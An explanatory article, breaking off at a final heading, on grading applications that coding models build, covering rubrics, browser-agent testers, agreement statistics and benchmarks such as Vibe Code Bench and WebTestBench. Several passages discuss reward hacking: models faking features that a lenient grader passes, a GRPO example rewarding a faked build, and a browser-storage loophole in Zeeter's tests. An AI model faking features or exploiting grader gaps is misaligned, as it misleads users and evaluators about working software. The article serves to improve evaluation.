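# Grading open-ended application builds with rubrics, model judges and end-to-end tests

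## Why a newly built application is hard to grade

Coding models, language models that write and run software, can turn a request of a few sentences into a complete program. An application build is a working, usable program that a model creates from a written request, without starting from existing code. Most builds in the research literature are web applications, which people use through a browser. They usually have three parts: the pages (the frontend), a program on a server that responds to the pages (the backend), and a database that stores the data. Developers grade builds to compare models and to train them.

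Older measures of coding skill rely on unit tests, small programs that call a piece of code with a known input and check the output. Unit tests work when the task specifies the form of the answer. In HumanEval, the model completes a function whose name and inputs are given in the exercise. In SWE-bench, the model repairs a bug in an existing project, and the project's tests check whether the repair works. A request for a new application specifies almost nothing about the form of the code.

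### One request, two correct builds

Suppose someone asks two models to build a shared task list where people can sign in, add tasks, tick them off, and see what everyone else has added. The first model returns build A, which opens on a sign-in page and then shows the list under a text field and an "Add task" button. Its database has one table for users and another for tasks. The second model returns build B, where people sign in through a panel over the list. A plus sign opens a small window for adding a task, with a button labeled "Save", and the database stores each list and its tasks as a single document. Both builds fully satisfy the request.

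An engineer writes a scripted browser test for build A. The script opens the page, types "buy milk" into the text field, clicks the button and checks that "buy milk" appears in the list. To find each element, it needs a locator, an address that picks out one element of the page. *Leveraging Flexible Tree Matching to Repair Broken Locators in Web Automation Scripts* (2021) gives three locators for the same submit button: `/form/input[2]` (the second input in the form), `/form/input[@value="Send"]` (the input with the label "Send") and `input[@type="submit"]` (any input of the submit type). Adding a field before the button breaks the first locator, changing the label breaks the second, and making the button from another kind of page element breaks the third. On build B, the same script stops when it tries to type, because the text field does not exist until someone clicks the plus sign.

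Locators break even within a single application as its developers revise it. *ReproBreak* (2026) cites an analysis of 1,065 test breakages across 453 versions of web applications, in which fragile locators caused 73.6% of the failures. *Similarity-based web element localization for robust test automation* (2022) explains that an absolute locator gives the whole path from the top of the page to the element, so moving a menu item from third place to fifth is enough to break it. A locator that uses an element's ID lasts longer, but it breaks if a developer changes the ID. There is no reason to expect two programs that different models wrote from scratch to share locators at all.

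One remedy is to label page elements so that test scripts can find them. The prompts in *E2Edev* (2025) tell a model to add a `data-testid` attribute, which only test scripts use, to every button, input and link of a web project without changing its behavior. The labels help only if the script knows them. A specification (the written description of what the application must do) can list them in advance, but then it no longer resembles what an ordinary person would ask for, and part of the grade measures whether the model copied the labels correctly.

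The other remedy is a tester that does not need addresses. A browser agent is a model that operates a web page by clicking, typing and reading what appears. Given the instruction "add a task called buy milk", it can find the "Add task" button in build A and the plus sign in build B. *Vibe Code Bench* (Tran, Nashold and colleagues, 2026) uses a browser agent to follow written test steps for this reason.

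### What a grader needs

A browser agent only provides a way to inspect the task list. Someone must still decide what to check and how to turn the results into a score.

An acceptance test checks that a required feature works, in terms of what a user does and sees. Both builds can pass the test "A signed-in user can add a task and then see it in the list", but "The page has an 'Add task' button" wrongly fails build B. A rubric is a written list of such criteria. A requirement tree is a rubric that splits broad requirements into narrower ones until each can be checked alone.

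Writing the criteria is hard because people specify so little. *WebCraftBench* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) collected 369 real requests from a company-internal site where users ask models for applications. The median request was 105 characters long, and 63.4% of the requests did not fully specify what the user wanted. Three models each drafted a checklist for every request, one of them merged the drafts by majority vote, and human experts checked the result. The criteria had to describe something observable in the finished application, without prescribing how to build it or adding demands the user never made. Requests had 13.8 criteria on average, with a range of 2 to 77. For the task list, this procedure leaves open questions such as whether a user may delete someone else's task. The request doesn't specify this, so a rubric that tests for either answer grades the model on a guess about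 what the user wanted.

The grade also depends on the scoring rule. If the task list has ten criteria and a build fails only the one about seeing other people's tasks, a rule that counts the share of criteria met gives it 90%, even though users can't share the list. An all-or-nothing rule gives it zero, the same as a build that never starts. *VISTA* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026), whose applications come from design files, scores every control once for matching its position in the design and once for working correctly. It multiplies the two scores, so a perfectly placed button that does nothing gets zero.

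### What a grader can observe

Source code is the easiest evidence to collect. A model judge, a language or vision-language model that scores a build, can read the files of build A and find the function that saves a task. But the files do not show whether a user can reach that function. Liu's team describes a broken button on the entry page that blocks every feature behind it, while the code for those features is still present and earns credit. In the task list, a broken sign-in button would have the same effect.

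A judge that accepts images can assess layout and legibility from a screenshot. But the first screenshot of build A contains a sign-in form and no tasks. A screenshot also doesn't show whether a button works, and broken controls are common. When Guo and colleagues audited the web applications of 12 coding systems, 90.1% of the applications they scored had at least one control that gave no response. Appearance is also weak evidence of an individual build's usability. In the scores that Liu and colleagues collected, visual quality and usability correlated at 0.85 when they averaged the scores for each model's builds, but at only 0.36 across individual builds.

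A browser agent can settle much of this by pressing the button on the live page, but a reported failure is hard to interpret. If the agent overlooks the plus sign in build B, it will report that nobody can add a task, just as it would for a build without the feature. Liu and colleagues try to reduce that uncertainty with a tool that attaches a counter to each JavaScript statement in the build and shows after every click how much of the code has run. When three actions in a row run nothing new, a separate model reads the unused code and suggests what to try next. On 360 builds by one model, this guidance cut the number in which the agent exercised less than 90% of the functions from 139 to 99. The researchers then inspected the builds below 70% by hand and found mostly genuine faults, such as an entry page that shows an error at once. So the method helps to distinguish a broken application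 from an agent that missed something, although more than a quarter of the builds still fell below 90%.

Grading an application from its code and grading it by using the live page tend to produce opposite errors. *WebDevJudge* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) gave the same test cases to judges that read the code and to an agent that used the page. The code readers accepted too many broken features, and the agent rejected too many working ones.

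*FullStack-Agent* (Lu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes a generated website whose form submits and shows a success notice although the site stores nothing. This is a faked feature, an interface element that looks functional but has no working logic or real data behind it. The software company Replit searches for such features in its own testing. To detect them, Lu and colleagues collect the database log entries that appear while the agent uses the page, and they credit a step only if those entries match what the step should have written. Database checks can still miss failures elsewhere in the application, such as a correctly stored task that never appears on other users' pages. They are also hard to standardize. One build may keep a table of tasks while another keeps documents, so no fixed query works on both, and a model again has to interpret what it reads.

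### How to measure the grader

A grader can pass something that does not work (a false pass) or fail something that does (a false fail). False passes lower precision, which is the share of passed items that really work. False fails lower recall, which is the share of working items that the grader passes. People who try the application themselves usually decide which items really work.

The most common summary is the agreement rate: the share of items on which two graders, often a model and a human, give the same verdict. It is easy to understand and easy to inflate. Suppose a human tester goes through 100 steps and finds that 80 work. A grader that passes every step without looking agrees with the human on 80 of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

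kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the two would match if each kept its overall pass rate but handed out verdicts at random. The human passes 80% of steps and the careless grader passes 100%, so both say "pass" 0.8 × 1.0 = 80% of the time, and both say "fail" 0.2 × 0 = 0% of the time. Chance agreement is 0.80, observed agreement is 0.80, and kappa is 0 / 0.20 = 0. Compare a grader that looks at the steps and makes mistakes in both directions:

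| | Passes everything | Looks, with mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Working steps it passes (of 80) | 80 | 70 |
| Broken steps it passes (of 20) | 20 | 10 |
| Agreement rate | 80% | 80% |
| Precision | 80% | 87.5% |
| Recall | 100% | 87.5% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.375 |

An agreement rate alone doesn't show how much of the agreement is due to chance. When Guo's group compared its automatic probes with people who inspected screenshots from before and after each action, the two agreed in 88% of cases, with a kappa of 0.68. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced agreement in about 62% of cases.

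The baseline also depends on whether the grader scores one build on its own (single grading), as in everything discussed so far, or chooses the better of two (pairwise comparison). In pairwise comparison, a coin toss agrees with a human about half the time. Liu and colleagues scored both builds in 197 pairs, and the higher score went to the build people preferred in 168 of them, or 85.3%. In 24 of the 29 misses, the two scores were close. This result is useful for ranking builds, but it does not mean that 85% of the individual checks were right.

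### From score to reward

A benchmark averages the grades of many builds, so one false pass raises a model's score only slightly. A false pass can do more harm in reinforcement learning, where the model makes several attempts at a request, a grader gives each one a number called the reward, and training makes the better-rewarded attempts more likely. GRPO, a common method, weights each attempt by its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a model builds four task lists. Three are honest attempts with real faults and get 0. The fourth is faked and loses every task when the user reloads the page, but the grader misses this and gives it 1. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so training pushes the model toward the faked build with a weight of about +1.73 and away from each honest one with a weight of about −0.58. This makes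 the model more likely to fake later builds, and it will have many more chances to do so.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of such grader errors, most of them on mathematics and short programs. If errors are random, the learning signal shrinks by a factor J = 1 − (share of broken items passed) − (share of working items failed). The careless grader in the table has J = 1 − 1 − 0 = 0, so the model learns nothing from it. The other has J = 1 − 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.375, so in principle the model still learns in the right direction, but more slowly. Errors that follow a pattern are more dangerous, because the model can learn the pattern.

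Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained small models on sums with decimals and planted errors in an otherwise perfect checker. When the checker rejected correct answers in a certain format, the models stopped using that format and learning was only delayed. When it accepted any answer containing "Certainly", progress stalled below the normal level. When it accepted any answer containing "python", the models began writing code-like text with an arbitrary number as its output, and accuracy fell almost to zero. This collapse could happen even when the checker passed very few wrong answers at the start.

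An application that reports a successful save without saving anything looks closer to the "python" case, since the model fakes the feature instead of building it. This is an analogy from arithmetic, however, and Gupta and Joshi found no training studies of graders for agentic work, the category nearest to application building. They report that *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) shows that reversing the reward for up to 15% of groups of attempts at programming tasks lowered scores by less than two points. But in the same paper, a model whose rewards came from a small model judge, with high recall but lower precision, peaked at 0.704 on real unit tests, against 0.871 with a larger judge. Each judge had a single training run, so the gap cannot be attributed to precision alone.

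Graders that use rubrics err mostly toward accepting. Gupta and Joshi cite a weak judge with 19.8% false passes and 4.4% false fails on science questions. Error rates also vary with the model being graded. In one study they cite, a model that checked answers without a reference rejected 68% of a weaker model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. Gupta and Joshi therefore ask researchers to report both error rates on the trained model's own outputs, at the start and end of training.

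## Vibe Code Bench, where a browser agent follows written test steps

*Vibe Code Bench v1.1.1* (2026) is the current version of a benchmark whose makers prepared test steps in advance for a browser agent to follow. Vals AI, a company that tests language models and publishes their scores, first released the benchmark in November 2025. It consists of 100 application specifications with a total of 964 workflows and 10,131 substeps. A workflow is a sequence of related user actions, such as writing, editing and deleting a post, and a substep is one action or check within that sequence. The published scores come from 50 of the applications, and the other 50 are a private validation set.

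### How the specifications and tests came about

Language models produced the first list of ideas, drawing on consulting case studies, freelance jobs and typical start-up products. Product managers and software engineers then reviewed each specification in several rounds and kept it under one page, in non-technical language. Krishnan (2025), in *Behind the Scenes of Vibe Code Bench*, the company's own account of the project, gives the standard they worked to: independent developers should each be able to read the text and build an application that passes every test. Software engineers checked every test three times, to be sure that it passes when the feature works and fails when the feature is broken or missing. (On its website the company still gives a figure of 20 to 60 tests per application, which does not fit 964 workflows for 100 applications.)

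The one full example the team has published is Zeeter, a social network for short messages. Its specification requires accounts and profiles, posts of up to 280 characters, a feed that members can sort by Newest or Trending, search, follows, likes, comments and a notifications page. The builder chooses the layout and button wording. Ten workflows with 80 substeps test the app. In the workflow for editing and deleting posts, the agent signs up as `zeeter_3` with a given email address and password, creates a post, replaces its text and checks that only the new text shows. It then deletes the post and checks that it is gone from the home feed and the member's profile. The steps don't name any page elements.

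A test is fair only if the builder could have known about it, but two of Zeeter's workflows check for messages that the specification does not mention. The agent looks for a message confirming the change after a member edits her profile, and for a message that the text is too long when a member tries to publish 281 characters. A build that shows the updated profile straight away, or that stops accepting characters after the 280th, follows the specification but fails the check. The general instructions that every model receives with the specification do ask for user feedback on all operations, so the builder had some warning. In November 2026 Vals AI reviewed the tests again, fixed or removed steps that were impossible or ambiguous, and said that every remaining check follows from the specification.

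### Why the steps describe what a user sees

The team originally wanted to grade with code. Krishnan reports that this raised the same dilemma as labeled page elements, because prescribing the program's structure would have made the requests unrealistic. The team instead described the wanted behavior in plain language and tried three ways of checking it: a language model that read the finished code and wrote unit tests to fit it, a language model that wrote browser scripts to fit it, and a browser agent that followed the description directly. Only the browser agent covered the functions well enough and agreed closely with human testers, so the team dropped the other two.

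Scripts work well when every model starts from the same program. In SWE-Lancer, which OpenAI published in 2025, models take on paid freelance jobs in an existing codebase. Professional engineers wrote the end-to-end tests, which are scripts that operate the application the way a user would. An engineer can look up the login field and the save button before writing such a script. This isn't possible for Zeeter, because no model has built it yet when the tests are written.

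The browser agent has to interpret what it sees, so it can be wrong, and every interpretation costs money. A script costs almost nothing to rerun and normally returns the same verdict. Krishnan put the cost of the agent at 10 to 20 dollars per application in 2025, often more than it cost to have the model build the application. Vals AI now reports about 2 dollars with a newer agent.

### From a running application to a score

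The coding model works alone for up to five hours in an isolated environment with a terminal, a file editor and a browser, and it can't ask questions. Every model must use React for the pages and Supabase as the database service, and it gets a payment service in test mode and a mail server that catches outgoing messages. These rules make the builds more alike than they would be in real use, and the team lists the single set of tools as a limitation. The finished project must start from one command, or it scores zero.

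Once the application runs, the browser agent tests the workflows one at a time. It receives screenshots and the page structure, can take up to 100 actions per workflow, and marks each substep as passed or failed. In the team's early 2026 study, the agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and a workflow passed when at least 90% of its substeps passed. An application's score is the percentage of its workflows that pass, and the benchmark score is the average over the 50 applications.

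Krishnan says that the team took the 90% threshold from the rate at which human testers agreed with each other. A workflow with fewer than ten substeps had to pass all of them, since one miss in nine leaves 88.9%, and a workflow with ten to nineteen could miss only one. Seven of Zeeter's ten workflows have fewer than ten substeps.

Where the slack did apply, it could hide a missing feature. Two Zeeter workflows cover notifications, and in each, only the last of eleven substeps checks that the notification has arrived. A build whose notifications page is always empty passes ten of eleven, or 90.9%. In the sorting workflow, only the last of ten substeps checks the order under Trending, so a build whose Trending button changes nothing passes nine of ten. A Zeeter build with both features faked would have passed all ten workflows and scored 100%.

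In November 2026 Vals AI changed the rule so that a workflow passes only if every substep does. The same faked Zeeter would get 70%. The company also added a model judge that reviews each failed check against the screenshots, the state of the page and the agent's actions. A failure counts only if this evidence supports it, which should reduce false fails. The judge does not review checks that passed, so it cannot correct a false pass.

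The stricter rule still misses faults that no substep checks for. Zeeter's workflows often need two members, and the agent plays both in one browser by signing out and signing in again. A build that kept all accounts and posts in that browser's storage, with no server, could pass every workflow, even though people on other computers would never see the posts. The model's instructions require a real database, but the published substeps check only what appears on the screen. It is unknown whether any model has exploited this weakness in the tests.

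### What the first study found

The team graded 16 models. GPT-5.3-Codex came first with 61.8%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 with 57.6%, and Grok 4.1 Fast came last with 1.2%. Scores for individual applications tended toward the extremes. Among the five best models, 12.8% of applications got zero and 8.8% got 100%. Among the five worst, 73.2% got zero. In Zeeter, for example, every workflow includes a sign-up, so a broken sign-up form makes all ten fail, however good the rest of the program is. The team found that better models scored higher mainly because fewer of their applications got zero.

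The researchers also sorted the failed workflows of applications that did start:

| Cause of failure | Share |
|---|---|
| The feature is missing | 46.7% |
| Sign-up, login or user roles do not work | 20.4% |
| The application blocks an action it should allow | 14.8% |
| Something does not display, or the agent cannot reach a page | 6.0% |
| Wrong data or faulty server logic | 1.9% |
| Other | 10.2% |

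The 1.9% for wrong data seems low, given that the website described earlier reported a successful save but stored nothing. This may be partly because the agent never looks in the database, so bad data counts only when it shows up in a later substep.

Applications that needed both email and payments were much harder than those that needed neither. The average score across all models fell from 34.2% to 13.5%, and GPT-5.3-Codex fell from 71.3% to 29.6%, though only seven applications needed both. Vibe Code Bench also reports a drop from 44.3% on easy applications to 6.0% on hard ones, but it defines difficulty by how often the 16 models passed, so a drop was bound to appear.

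Models that used the browser more while building scored higher. Across the 16 models, browser calls per application correlated with the score at 0.72, and the correlation stayed the same when the researchers controlled for the time each model took. GPT-5.2 made 26.4 browser calls per application and scored 53.5%, while GPT-5.2-Codex made 9.4 and scored 37.9%. The researchers did not run the same model with and without self-testing, so stronger models may simply both use the browser more and build better applications. In the closest experiment, they removed image input on 20 applications, which lowered the scores of GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro but hardly affected Claude Opus 4.6.

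### Whether people agree with the agent

For the human check, the team chose six specifications and had Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each build all six, which gave 18 applications with 1,401 substeps in total. Two reviewers from a pool of three marked every substep of each application by hand. They did not know which model had built it, and they saw only the interface, not the code or the browser's error log. Four models then each acted as the browser agent, with one run per application. The table gives the share of substeps on which a model and a reviewer reached the same verdict.

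| Model as browser agent | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Reviewer C | All reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87.5% | 86.0% | 86.2% | 86.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86.0% | 86.7% | 86.0% | 86.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.4% | 84.5% | 83.7% | 84.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 48.0% | 33.5% | 31.8% | 36.1% |

The human reviewers agreed with each other on 88.6% to 93.6% of substeps, depending on the pair. Three of the four models come within a few points of that range. The team picked Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the benchmark because it had the highest agreement rate, but its lead over Sonnet 4.6 was a tenth of a point on 18 applications, which is too small to show that it is the better judge.

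Vibe Code Bench reports these as plain agreement rates, without Cohen's kappa or the share of substeps that worked, so it is unclear how far the 86.4% agreement exceeds chance. If the reviewer and the agent each passed 60% of substeps, chance alone would give 52% agreement, and kappa would be about 0.72. If each passed 90%, chance would give 82%, and kappa would be only about 0.24. Substeps also depend on each other. When nobody can sign up, the agent and the reviewer both fail every substep behind the sign-up page, so one easy observation counts as dozens of agreements.

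Some of the disagreements came from mistakes by the human testers. Krishnan reports that the agent was often more persistent than they were and found working features that they had marked as failed. The study measures whether the agent reads the screen as a person does, so it would not detect hidden faults that both miss because they see only the screen.

GPT-5.2 was the outlier, agreeing with the reviewers on barely a third of substeps, although it was among the best at building applications. Vibe Code Bench offers no explanation, and its appendices give settings only for the Sonnet agent. GPT-5.2 may have marked every substep as failed, in which case its agreement with each reviewer would equal the share of substeps that reviewer failed. That share would be between a third and a half, which is plausible for builds by these three models. GPT-5.2 also cost only 9 cents per workflow, against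 $1.48 for Sonnet 4.6, as one would expect of an agent that stops early. A poor fit between the model and the browser software could have had the same effect.

Much higher agreement seems possible. *ViBench*, which the section on Replit takes up, reports 99% agreement with human experts over 1,082 steps.

### What step errors do to a workflow

The team measured agreement on substeps, but the score counts workflows. Going from one to the other can magnify errors. Take a ten-step workflow in which everything works, and suppose that the agent wrongly fails each good step 14% of the time, independently of the others. The 14% is roughly the disagreement between Sonnet 4.5 and the reviewers. Under the 90% rule the workflow passes if the agent makes no mistake or exactly one:

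0.86¹⁰ + 10 × 0.14 × 0.86⁹ = 0.22 + 0.36 = 0.58

So a fully working workflow would pass about 58% of the time. If every step has to pass, only the first term remains, and the figure drops to 22%. Now suppose the agent instead never fails a working step but accepts each broken one 14% of the time.

| Ten-step workflow | Passes under the 90% rule | Passes if every step must pass |
|---|---|---|
| All steps work, 14% of good steps wrongly failed | 58% | 22% |
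| One step is broken, 14% of broken steps wrongly passed | 100% | 14% |
| Two steps are broken, 14% of broken steps wrongly passed | 26% | 2% |

The stricter rule protects much better against broken features, but it also makes the agent's false fails much more damaging to an application's score, so it makes sense that Vals AI introduced the review of failed checks in the same update.

In practice, the disagreement includes both false passes and false fails, and Vibe Code Bench does not publish the split. Independent false fails can't account for all of it, because at a 14% rate even flawless builds would have averaged about 58%, and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 81.9% on the easier applications. Some of the disagreement must come from false passes, reviewer mistakes, or false fails concentrated in a few steps. Without the split, we can't tell whether the published scores are too high or too low.

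The researchers also tested how much scores vary when grading is repeated. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded each of 18 unchanged builds five times, from a panel of six specifications and the same three source models. The standard error of the average score was 1.0 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro's builds, 1.2 for GPT-5.2's and 3.0 for Claude Sonnet 4.6's. When each model built every application five times and the agent graded each new build once, the standard errors rose to 3.5, 4.0 and 5.0 points. The researchers concluded that most of the variation comes from building, about 92% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 and 73.5% for Sonnet 4.6. The Sonnet 4.6 share is probably too high, because the variation between new builds already includes grading noise. Subtracting that noise leaves about 64%.

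One build can be a lucky draw. Gemini's unchanged builds averaged 37.6%, while its five fresh attempts averaged 19.4%.

Vibe Code Bench cites the small differences between reruns as support for its rankings. These differences show that the grader is consistent, but not that it is accurate. An agent that marked every substep as failed would give the same score on every rerun, with a standard error of zero. Only the comparison with human reviewers revealed GPT-5.2's grading errors. That comparison pools the builds of all three source models, so it does not show whether the Claude agent errs more often on one company's builds than on another's.

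### The scores since the stricter rule

On December 3, 2026, Vals AI listed 53 models under the new rule. Claude Fable 5.2 led with 83.52%, followed by Claude Sonnet 5.5 with 80.88%, Gemini 4 Neon with 80.23% and GPT-6.2 Sol with 79.48%. The last model scored 2.98%. When Vals AI introduced the rule, it regraded its existing builds instead of requesting new ones, and all scores fell. Scores from before and after the change are therefore not comparable, even for the same model.

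Human reviewers differ on 6% to 11% of substeps, which makes high scores hard to interpret. If their errors were independent and equally common, each reviewer would be wrong on about 3% to 6% of substeps, and a single reviewer would pass all ten steps of a flawless workflow only 53% to 71% of the time. Claude Fable 5.2 scores above 80%, though its builds are presumably not flawless. The reviewers may have disagreed mostly over a few unclear steps that Vals AI has since repaired, or the new grader may pass things that a person would fail. Only a new human comparison could settle this. Vals AI gives no human agreement rate for the new grader, and the 86.4% figure is for an agent it no longer uses.

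Claude Fable 5.2's score of 83.5% limits how often the new grader could be wrongly failing good steps. If the grader's errors were independent and every build were perfect, it would be wrongly failing just under 2% of good steps, and any real fault in the builds would make that figure smaller. The score puts no such limit on false passes, because a grader that accepted everything would also produce high scores.

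Only the large gaps on the list are still informative. The models in places 2 to 14 lie within 5.5 points of each other, and the first study reported error margins of about four to five points for its leading models. Some of the models in places 2 to 14 differ more clearly in price than in quality. An October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reached 74.6% at 58 cents per application, while Claude Fable 5.2 cost $22.13 per application.

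Vibe Code Bench deliberately does not grade design, code readability or security, so an application can get full marks and still leak its users' data.

### WebGameBench, where the agent decides what to check

In *WebGameBench*, You, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote specifications for 111 browser games, from puzzles to racing, and asked 12 coding agents to build them. Games suit the purpose because a short specification implies a lot of behavior, including controls, collisions, scores, winning, losing and restarting. The grader is a coding agent (OpenAI's Codex, running on GPT-5.4) that controls a Chrome browser. Instead of following written test steps, it reads the same specification as the builder, decides what to check and in which order, and plays the game for up to two hours. It may look at the source code to diagnose a fault, but it must base its verdict on what happens in the browser.

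Each game receives a single label. "Excellent" means the game meets the main requirements completely and reliably. "Usable" means a player can get through the main course of the game despite smaller defects. "Unusable" means the core of the game does not work or the game does not load. The best system, Claude Opus 4.7, built a game that was at least usable in 76.9% of cases and excellent in 20.2%. On the hardest games, the 14 tested configurations together produced a usable game in only 12.6% of attempts. In one failure, a version of Breakout loaded normally, but an error in its physics code stopped the controls from working as soon as the game began.

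You and colleagues had people play 43 of the games, with two independent tests for each. The agent agreed with them on whether a game was usable at all 66.7% of the time at medium reasoning effort, 82.1% at high and 85.0% at the highest level. More reasoning effort alone turned the same model from a poor grader into a fairly good one. Agreement on the exact label was only 50.0% even at the highest level.

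The sample is small. The percentages for the highest level fit 40 games better than 43, so a few games probably got no valid label. With 40 games, the true figure behind the 85.0% could plausibly be anywhere from about 71% to 93%. The 85.0% also isn't comparable with the 86.4% from Vibe Code Bench, which counts single steps. A verdict on a whole game is harder to agree on, although chance still produces a good deal of agreement when there are only two outcomes.

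Most of the errors on the exact label were 12 cases in which people called a game excellent and the agent called it only usable. This may be because the people judged whether a game could be started, played and finished, while the agent compared it with the whole specification. You et al. recommend using the automatic labels to count usable games and having humans review the excellent ones. The low rate of excellent games, 20.2% at best, is therefore partly due to the agent grading more strictly than the people did.

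When a Vibe Code Bench workflow fails, readers can see which step failed and dispute whether it was fair. The WebGameBench agent chooses its own checks, so when it finds no fault, the game may be sound or the agent may never have tried the thing that breaks. The label doesn't show which. Choosing good checks is a separate skill, which WebTestBench measures directly.

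## WebTestBench, where the tester must work out its own tests

An agent that tests an application without a prepared plan has to read the specification, write a checklist, run each check in the running application and report what is broken. Several research teams have studied these steps separately. Writing the checklist is often the hardest step, even when the specification is a single short sentence.

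### From one sentence to three tests

Suppose the specification of an office application contains the sentence "members can reserve a parking space". A tester can derive at least these three tests from it:

| Test | What the tester does | Expected result | Source of the expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary case | Ana, a member, reserves space 14 for Tuesday from 9:00 to 12:00 | The reservation appears in her list | The sentence states it |
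| Refused action | A visitor without an account tries to reserve space 14 | No reservation exists afterwards | The word "members" implies it |
| Conflict | Ben, another member, tries to reserve space 14 for Tuesday from 10:00 to 11:00 | Ana keeps the space and Ben does not get it | The tester infers it, because one space holds one car |

A tester that only turns the sentence into steps will write a test for the ordinary case and no others. A build that gives parking space 14 to both Ana and Ben will then get full marks, and no one will notice the double booking until they both arrive to park.

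A tester can also infer too much. Suppose it assumes that a reservation lasts all day, so it has Ana reserve space 14 for the morning and Ben reserve it for the afternoon, and expects the application to reject Ben's reservation. A build that takes reservations by the hour correctly accepts both but fails the check, while a build that blocks the space for the whole day passes. If these verdicts serve as rewards, training steers the model toward all-day reservations that nobody asked for.

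Even with the right rule, a tester that expects an error message when Ben asks for the occupied space will fail a build that instead leaves space 14 out of his list. Zeeter's message checks could fail a correct build in much the same way. A safer test checks only that Ana still has her reservation and Ben has none for that time.

### How WebTestBench scores a tester

In *WebTestBench*, Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave this whole task to ten models. They collected 451 ideas for web applications from developer communities and blogs, had GPT-5.1 rewrite them as clear instructions, and selected 100 after human review. Lovable, a commercial service that builds websites from a description, generated the applications, which fall into seven categories: presentation, search, tools, commerce, data management, workflow and user-generated content. The team left out games and real-time systems with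 many users because they change too fast for current browser agents to follow.

Human annotators wrote a reference checklist for each application and tried every item by hand. Of the 1,750 items, 448 failed. There are four types of item. Functionality items cover the main tasks under normal use. Constraint items cover the rules that keep an application out of impossible states. For example, two people must not be able to book a meeting room for overlapping times, which is similar to the parking conflict. Interaction items cover feedback, such as a notice after a booking, and content items cover whether the text and images fit the subject. Constraint items failed most often, at 32%, compared with 24% for functionality items.

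The defects are Lovable's own mistakes, not planted ones. But when an application had fewer than three, the annotators asked Lovable for more features or changed the instruction until enough defects appeared. The 448 failures therefore don't show how often Lovable fails in ordinary use.

The testing agent first writes a checklist of at most 20 items from the instruction alone. It then operates the application in a browser for up to 150 turns and marks each item as passed or failed. Another model, Qwen3.5-27B, matches the agent's items to the reference items by meaning. Coverage is the share of reference items with at least one match.

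The defect scores use precision and recall, but here a defect is the thing to find, so the two terms change places compared with the introduction. Precision is the share of reported defects that are real, and false fails lower it. Recall is the share of real defects that the agent reports, and false passes lower it. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the reference checklist for the parking application has four items, and two of the features are broken:

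| Reference item | Truth | Agent's verdict | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A member can reserve a free space | Works | Pass | Correct pass |
| Two members cannot hold one space at the same time | Broken | Fail | Defect found |
| A visitor cannot reserve a space | Works | Fail | False alarm |
| Cancelling a reservation frees the space | Broken | No check written | Defect missed |

Coverage is 3 of 4, or 75%. One of the two reported defects is real, and the agent found one of the two real defects, so precision, recall and F1 are all 50%. A reference item that the agent never checked counts as passed.

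If the agent had also failed the build for not blocking the space all day, the agent's score would not change, because that check matches nothing on the reference list. So WebTestBench doesn't measure the harm from such wrong inferences, although they would lower a build's grade if the agent were the grader. For the same reason, it gives no credit for a sensible check that the annotators didn't think of, which Kong and colleagues name as a limitation.

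### Better at checking than at knowing what to check

The ten models covered between 60.1% and 66.0% of the reference items, and the best was Step-3.5-Flash, an open-weight model. They covered 76% to 83% of functionality items but only 40% to 54% of constraint items. Short checklists don't explain the gap, since in a sample of 60 the agents wrote 19 items on average, while the reference lists for the same applications had 17.6. Some of the gap may come from the method, because the annotators adjusted their lists to the finished application, which the agent had not yet seen when it wrote its own.

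No model reached an F1 of 30%. To find out how much of the problem came from the models' own checklists, the team gave four of the models the reference checklist and had them do only the checking. The table gives precision and recall in brackets.

| Model | Coverage | F1 with its own checklist | F1 with the reference checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 63.1% | 26.4% (25.8%, 33.3%) | 46.8% (47.0%, 63.4%) |
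| MiMo-V2-Flash | 63.5% | 25.1% (34.8%, 24.6%) | 31.9% (44.3%, 30.4%) |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 66.0% | 23.4% (34.6%, 20.8%) | 40.9% (53.4%, 38.7%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63.7% | 21.9% (32.1%, 19.7%) | 49.2% (61.0%, 47.4%) |

These F1 scores are worse than they look, because F1 doesn't count the working items that an agent correctly passes. An agent that received the reference checklist and marked all 1,750 items as failed would find all 448 defects with a precision of 25.6%, for an F1 of about 41%. Step-3.5-Flash only matches that figure, and MiMo-V2-Flash falls below it. With a checklist of its own that covered 63% of the defects, the same agent would get about 36%, more than any of the ten models did with theirs.

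The factor J from Gupta and Joshi's review estimates how much of the learning signal survives random grading errors, counting both missed defects and working items wrongly marked as failures. With its own checklist, GPT-5.1 missed 66.7% of the defects, and its precision implies that it wrongly failed about 33% of the working items. J is therefore close to zero, and a model trained on these verdicts would learn almost nothing. With the reference checklist, GPT-5.1 missed 36.6% of the defects and wrongly failed about 25% of the working items, which raises J to about 0.39. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, J rises from about 0.05 to 0.37. These estimates are rough, because the published figures are averages over applications, and an application in which the agent reported no defect probably counts as zero precision. Newer models may do better than these, which date from late 2025 and early 2026.

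The reference checklist helped most with constraints, the unstated rules an application should follow. With it, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached an F1 of 66.7% on constraint items but only 34.5% on functionality items. Kong and colleagues explain that a broken constraint leaves clear evidence on the page. In the parking application, that evidence would be two names listed for one space at the same hour, which an agent can easily see if it thinks to try a second reservation.

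Many false alarms occurred because the agents treated a page that was still loading or updating as broken. GPT-5.2 made about 62 browser calls per application, and only two of them were instructions to wait. The agents often missed defects because they tended to pass an item when they saw no clear evidence either way. Content items had the lowest scores, perhaps partly because the team's prompt told the agents to rely on the page's code and not to use screenshots.

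### Deriving the expected result from the page

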